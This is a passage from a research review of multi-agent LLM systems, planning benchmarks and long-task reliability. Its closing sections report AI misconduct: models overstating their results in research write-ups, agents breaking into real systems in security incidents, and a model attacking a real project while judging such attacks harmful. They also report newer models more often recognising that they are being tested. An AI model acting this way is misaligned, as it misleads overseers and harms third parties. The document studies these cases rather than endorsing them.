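It would be easy to read 17.2 as 17 times as many wrong answers, but that is impossible here. Single agents failed about half the time, so a team could at most fail about twice as often. The factor estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the logs. The researchers also calculated a plainer ratio:

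team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

This was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Teams that check their work do better on both measures, but the plain ratio is a better guide to how many more tasks will fail.

The comparison also puts independent teams at a disadvantage, because their aggregator joined all the results without a vote, and voting is the main reason to run several agents separately. When the researchers fitted a formula to all 260 results, the amplification factor did not predict performance by itself once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

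Error rates give more direct evidence that checking helped. When agents or an orchestrator checked each other's work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. Independent teams made slightly more errors than single agents. But agents in hybrid teams misread messages or got out of step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

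The formula was meant to predict how well a given model, task and arrangement would do. Its accuracy is reported as a cross-validated R² of 0.373, where

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0. A score of 0.373 means the squared errors are 37% smaller than those from guessing the average, so a typical error is only about 21% smaller. To cross-validate the score, the researchers fitted the formula to four-fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted all of them.

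Most of this modest accuracy comes from the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. A formula with only these reached 0.360, and sixteen more parameters, including all the measures of coordination, added 0.013. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and scores on a benchmark not used in the fitting were much harder to predict.

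The same caution applies to the finding that more agents hurt once a single agent exceeds about 45%. In the formula, the benefit of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. This becomes negative when P exceeds 0.17, or a score of about 45%. However, the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Holding the other number fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above it.

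How well a task divides seems a better guide to whether a team will help than the single agent's score. A high score leaves less room for improvement, and the 45% rule matched 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers added later. But decentralized teams improved on single agents that already completed 62.9% of office tasks, and centralized teams did worse than single agents that completed only 34.4% of command-line tasks.

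### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Since M is computed from C, a result called the data processing inequality guarantees that

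I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. The documents settle the question, so they carry two bits about the answer. If a summary rules out only two of the four options, it carries one bit. An agent that reads only the summary will be right half the time at best, however clever it is.

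A single agent can also imitate any team. It could write the same summary from the documents and then answer from it as the second agent would, so the best possible single agent is at least as accurate as the best possible team.

The theorem applies to ideal readers, and real models are far from ideal. A chain of thought is also computed from the prompt, so it can't add information about the answer either, yet it often raises accuracy because it lets the model do more calculation before answering. Messages between agents might help for the same reason. The theorem also assumes that no new information comes from outside. A subagent that searches the web or runs a test can report information that wasn't in the original context, although a single agent could in principle do the same.

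Tran and Kiela discuss another exception, which arises when a model uses a long or confusing context badly. The model then effectively reads a damaged version of C, and the inequality no longer guarantees that this version contains more information than M. They tested this by corrupting the text of questions that need four linked facts. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better than a team that worked through the question in steps, but at 70% the team did better. Masking tokens gave a similar result, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

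They compared a single agent with five kinds of team on undamaged questions, under the same limit on reasoning tokens. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential and subtask teams, a planner divides the question. In the other three, each agent gets the whole question. The agents in one of these teams have roles such as solver or skeptic, those in another debate, and those in the third work independently and send their answers to a judge.

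| Token limit | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The results at 100 tokens are weak evidence about teamwork, because the models could hardly reason within that limit. Google's Gemini models also followed the limits only roughly, and wrote more visible reasoning over several calls than in a single call.

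With 10,000 tokens, the teams whose agents all saw the whole question almost caught up with the single agent. The teams that divided the question were still 2.7 and 3.9 points behind. This fits the idea that agents lose information when they hand over intermediate results. These figures are averages, though, and results differed between models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, debate scored 45.8% on the harder questions and the single agent scored 42.8%.

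Dividing the work did help on some questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and sometimes found an answer that the single agent had missed. It also drifted from the question more often. In 23 of those 124 questions, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response.

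### What goes wrong between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at failures directly. They studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators, and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the shares:

- **System design (44.2%):** agents ignore their task or role, repeat steps or don't recognise when to stop.
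- **Coordination between agents (32.3%):** agents drift off the task, ignore each other's input or fail to ask about something unclear.
- **Verification (23.5%):** agents stop too early, skip a check or approve a wrong result.

These shares describe how the tested teams failed, but they don't measure how much harm came from using a team. A single agent can also ignore an instruction or approve a wrong result, so only the middle group of failures is mostly specific to teams.

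Verification can also fail because each agent relies on the others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents that forecast a prediction market's outcome in stages. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. A team can even find an error and do nothing about it, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is monitoring without control. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls this failure "detection without consequence".

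In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much having to coordinate lowers models' scores on 32 kinds of puzzle that most models can solve alone. They split each puzzle into two partial views and gave one to each of two copies of a model, which could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages. In a maze, for instance, each agent saw only some of the squares. They also gave both views to a single agent, to check whether combining them was difficult in itself. The table gives average scores for 11 models.

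| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (such as mazes) | 74.8% | 69.9% | 42.6% |
| Relational (such as family trees) | 89.7% | 86.9% | 69.7% |
| Constraints (such as schedules) | 86.7% | 84.1% | 73.8% |

Pairs of agents that each saw part of a puzzle scored an average of 28% lower than one agent that saw all of it. The loss was 44% on spatial puzzles, where one wrong step makes the rest of a path wrong, and 15% on constraint puzzles. A single agent given both views had little trouble combining them, so 80% to 86% of the loss came from having to combine them through conversation. More capable models lost less, but even the best scored lower in pairs.

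Pairs that failed were more likely to have skipped at least one of four steps: basing every claim on something an agent had seen, asking the partner for missing facts, combining both views before proposing an answer, and recalculating before accepting it. In one maze, an agent wrote out a combined map that marked one square as a wall, then listed the same square as open while checking its route. It ended the conversation in that same message, so its partner had no chance to point out the contradiction.

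Sun and colleagues then added an instruction for each of the four steps to the prompt. This recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 points), and the conversations took fewer turns on average. Without the instruction to recalculate, the prompt recovered only about 10%. A second agent seems most useful as a check when it redoes the work instead of simply agreeing.

The experiment splits information among several agents, even though one agent could easily have handled all of it. It therefore measures the drawbacks of coordination but none of the benefits a team might bring to a larger job.

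### When a fresh context is worth the handoff

Tran and Kiela's questions fit easily into one context, and each fact leads to the next, so dividing the work among agents offers little benefit and could do much harm. Anthropic's research tasks involve far more reading, much of which agents can do separately. Anchan and Sen (2026) give a simple model of this difference in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their model, a single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up. A new agent starts with a short context, but the summary it receives may leave out information.

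Their example is an agent that works through a long list of financial transactions, one per step. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss of reliability is defined as −log(1 − ε). These losses add up over the steps, and if the total is G, the chance of finishing without an error is e⁻ᴳ. Suppose each step adds k tokens to the context, each token in the context adds λ to the loss at every later step, each handoff adds a loss of h, and each summary is s tokens long.

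Now compare one agent with a chain of agents that do one step each. Over L steps, the single agent's growing context costs it an extra

λk × L(L − 1)/2

while the handoffs cost the team

(L − 1) × (h + λs)

The team does better when the first amount is larger, which happens when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With Anchan and Sen's illustrative values (k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02), the right-hand side is 21.5, so the team does better on tasks of 22 or more steps. But handing over after every step is rarely the best choice. The table shows the chance of an error-free run at these values, assuming a fresh agent fails on its first step about 1% of the time.

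| Steps | One agent | New agent every 5 steps | New agent every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

If a longer context does no harm, λ is zero and the single agent never does worse, which is Tran and Kiela's result. If handoffs lose no information, using a new agent for every step is best. MAKER came close to this case by passing on the full position of the disks rather than a summary.

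Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model, on lists where some transactions referred back to earlier ones. They measured the two drawbacks separately and used the results to predict that starting a new agent every five steps would begin to outperform a single agent at about 10 steps. It did outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test shorter lists, where the single agent should have done better.

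A long context may do less damage than it seems to. In another test, the researchers put up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text before arithmetic problems. Wrong answers barely increased, from 5.5% in the shortest context to 6.0% in the longest, but the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this with less compute than adding an agent.

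An orchestrator has a context limit too. Liu, Kong and Pei point out in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) that an orchestrator can read m-token reports from all N agents only if N × m fits in its context window. A 200,000-token window, for example, can hold 2,000-token reports from at most 100 agents. Adding a layer of managers to summarize the reports allows more agents, but each extra round of summaries can lose more information.

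Even when a task suits a team, much depends on who divides it. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to work out investors' transactions from long tables of prices. Experts gave each investor's records to separate agents, one to extract the data and one to calculate, and used ordinary code to coordinate them. With this division, GPT-5 scored 96.5, compared with 57.0 with a vote, and the cost was only about 16% higher. Six systems that organised their own teams gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at two to five times the cost, and many of them made several attempts at the whole problem instead of dividing it. The experts' division barely helped the older GPT-4o, whose score rose from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it made too many mistakes even with a short context.

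## Do these methods improve planning and reliability on long tasks?

The experts who divided up the investors' records had planned the work before any agent started. On most long tasks, a system has to make the plan itself, carry it out and notice when it isn't working. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. It might devise a sound plan but make a mistake at step 400, or carry out every step of an unworkable plan correctly. A single score for the whole task doesn't distinguish between these failures, so the most useful experiments isolate one of them.

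### A planning problem with four blocks

Researchers have long tested planning programs on Blocksworld, a family of problems about stacking blocks. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned such problems into a test for language models. In one of them, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to get the orange block on top of the red one. The model can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. GPT-4 gave this plan:

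1. Lift the yellow block off the orange one and put it on the table.
2. Lift the red block off the blue one and put it on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one.

A program checks that the rules allow every action and that the final arrangement meets the goal. This plan passes, although the second step is unnecessary. Any valid plan passes the main test. In separate tests, the model must find the most efficient plan, judge someone else's plan, or make a new plan after an unexpected change.

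PlanBench also has a "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, which gives the actions and relations misleading names. The underlying problems are identical, so a conventional planning program solves them just as easily. The table shows results from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) for 600 problems with three to five blocks, using prompts with no solved examples.

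| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Of these, only o1-preview is a reasoning model. The jump suggests that training models to reason at length improved their planning, though OpenAI hadn't disclosed what else it had changed. But on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved only 24%. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner that searches systematically for a solution, solved all 600 original problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each.

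Newer models vary widely on the Mystery version. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of these problems and GPT-5.4 only 33%. GPT-5.4 also solved 49% of ordinary delivery problems, a type on which o1-preview had reached 94%, so it may have run with little reasoning. Another language model graded the plans. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores on one test varied by up to 12 points.

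### Proposals from a model, checks from a program

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models should propose plans and leave the checking to other software. Their arrangement, LLM-Modulo, works as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. "Hard" critics check correctness, such as whether a trip stays within budget. "Soft" critics judge matters like style, and these can be language models.
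3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback may be only "try again", or it may list every fault.
4. The loop repeats until all the hard critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

Kambhampati and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be doing principled reasoning. This argument is weak against models that write long chains of thought, since the extra tokens add computation. The researchers reply that a chain of thought changes the question the model is answering.

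Their practical argument is stronger. Models often evaluate their own plans incorrectly, but a sound checker never accepts an invalid plan. Every plan the loop outputs is therefore correct, as long as the checker's rules describe the task accurately.

The system can still fail to produce any plan. With a checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, a model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of delivery problems, but only about 10% of Mystery problems. A checker can't approve a plan that the model never proposes. If each proposal is valid with probability q, the chance of at least one valid plan in n independent attempts is

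1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 15 attempts, this is 79% for q = 0.1 but only 14% for q = 0.01.

Better models gain more from a checker. On the 110 long Blocksworld problems, checking raised o1-preview's success from 24% to 98% within seven rounds, while the cost rose from $52 to $139. The weaker o1-mini improved only from 1% to 10%. On a travel-planning test, o1-preview went from 10% to 65% with checking. These gains reflect both the feedback and the extra attempts, since a sound checker can pick out a valid plan even if the model ignores its comments. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) also reports significant gains on four kinds of scheduling problem.

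In La Malfa and colleagues' system, language models only translate the problem into a formal planning language and repair the translation, and a conventional planner finds the plan. This raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% on PlanBench with or without the planner.

Handing the planning to a separate planner can also make results worse. La Malfa and colleagues found that their system lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20% on difficult versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. If the task is translated incorrectly for the planner, it works on the wrong problem, which can cancel out its advantage.

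### Do models still plan well when the names change?

A model is robust if it does about as well when someone rewords a task, adds irrelevant details or inserts errors. Early models failed the Mystery test badly by this standard. Kambhampati and colleagues took the failure as a sign that the models were retrieving familiar plans rather than working out new ones.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated this kind of test on much harder problems. They created 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. In a second version, they replaced all the names with random strings. The table shows the number of problems solved.

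| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Language models can now plan on their own, at least when any valid plan will do, judging by a comparison with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition and had 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps. Conventional planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less energy. An external check is also still useful, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the problems.

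GPT-5 solved about 26% fewer problems when the names in them were replaced with random ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer. Recognising well-known puzzles under their new names doesn't alone explain Gemini's performance. In its reasoning, Gemini identified four of the eight puzzle types from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but it solved seven fewer problems across those four types, the same drop as across the four it never identified. Gemini also wrote substantially more reasoning when the names were random, so it needed more computation to do nearly as well.

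### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail when puzzles become large enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could vary. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and then fell to almost zero.

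As the models approached the point of collapse, they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same problem size. Finding a solution should be harder than following one, so this suggested that the models had trouble executing the steps.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments and raised three main objections:

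- **Output limits:** at about ten tokens per move, the full list for 13 disks exceeds a limit of 64,000 tokens. Models sometimes also cut an answer short on purpose, explaining that they wanted to avoid making it too long.
- **Impossible puzzles:** in River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures.
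- **Answer format:** when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks. There were few trials, and a program for this famous puzzle may be easy to remember. It is evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out by hand.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because the models' first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. The full list of moves for eight disks would take only about 2,550 tokens, so the 64,000-token limit can't explain the failure, and shortening an answer to save space would not produce an illegal move.

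A retest with Gemini 2.5 Pro supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked the model to solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, which made each answer much shorter. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with problems starting at four disks. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

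On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble when there were just four or five pairs and a boat for three. The smaller puzzles have short solutions, but few sequences of moves solve them. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a plan is to find, though it greatly affects how hard the plan is to carry out.

These tests showed that output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks, and that the failures on large river crossings came from unsolvable puzzles. The collapse doesn't affect every system built from language models, since MAKER completed a 20-disk puzzle by giving each move to a separate agent. Whether the original failures count as failures of "reasoning" depends partly on whether the word includes carrying out a known procedure without mistakes.

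### Following a plan that is already correct

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested execution alone, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

Without written reasoning, most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, even though the smaller ones could also do each step.

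The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to separate the effect of a long context from that of the model's own earlier mistakes. With a completely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong totals, and more errors caused a larger drop. A model learns to continue text in a way that is consistent with it, so a history full of mistakes may make another mistake more likely.

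Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models, which could also do far more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. This is some of the clearest evidence that written reasoning improves reliability on long tasks. But a running total is easy to recalculate, and the inserted errors were in earlier turns. In the rebus experiment, where the wrong answers came from their own current reasoning, reasoning models got stuck on them.

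Using a fresh agent for every step avoids a bad history, but it also has a drawback. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this approach in *LEAD* on Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty space. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one of the other color. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers supplied the strategy.

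In the Tower of Hanoi, each move was about equally easy for the models. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. As in the bike problem, voting can't fix a mistake that most replies share. An agent that sees only the current position also can't tell that an earlier agent went wrong.

LEAD gives the model a little more context when a step looks doubtful:

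1. The program asks for the next move several times. If all the replies agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they differ, it asks the model to work out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the previous one.
3. It discards sequences that contradict moves already made, and takes a vote on the current move until one option leads by three.

Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct the move. The table shows how often o4-mini completed the puzzle.

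| Checkers of each color | One move at a time | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

Looking ahead helped most on the hardest moves, but it sometimes slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy ones. Different models found different moves hard, so a team of different models might avoid some of these failures. The best size for a subtask therefore depends on how often and where errors occur. Very small steps work well when errors are rare and scattered, but when errors cluster on a few steps, the model needs enough context to notice them.

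### What task-length estimates measure

The length of these puzzles is the number of steps needed to solve them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR found that this length was doubling about every seven months for the leading models on software tasks.

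A small improvement per step can produce growth like this. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate of s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 138 at p = 0.995, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* is named for this effect, in which progress that looks slow on short tests can mean rapid progress on long ones.

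The same formula shows that a model with a 50% success rate on long tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones. If a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and its errors come at a constant rate, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. Real agents can notice and repair errors, so the formula is only a rough guide.

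Progress has sped up since 2025, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's estimates measure the performance of the whole system, so they can't isolate the effect of chain of thought, tools or multi-agent interaction. Developers may change the training data, the amount of computation, the reasoning training and the harness all at once from one model to the next.

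### Noticing that the plan has failed

Some planning problems have no solution, and the right response is to say so. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could reach them. o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems but recognised only 27% of the altered ones as impossible. In 54% of cases it wrote out a full plan, which a conventional checker would have rejected, and in the rest it returned an empty plan without explanation.

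Open-ended research is harder to check. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. The write-ups alone don't show whether the models misjudged their work or reported it less accurately than they could have. Either way, anyone relying on those reports would have been misled about the project's progress.

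Agents can also give too little weight to evidence they already have. In September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The false instructions make the mistake easier to understand, but an agent that reliably checked its work should have stopped or asked when the evidence conflicted with them.

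The UK AI Security Institute found a sharper gap between what a model judged harmful and what it did. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, the institute replayed a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet the model often said such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked it separately.

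This resembles the earlier finding that a model's stated confidence can contain useful information without changing how long it reasons. When asked directly, a model can make a judgment that it may never form, or may not use, while pursuing a goal. These incidents can't be used to estimate how common such failures are in ordinary use, because they came from security tests with unusual instructions and permissions. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test, and it is unclear how much would carry over to real work.
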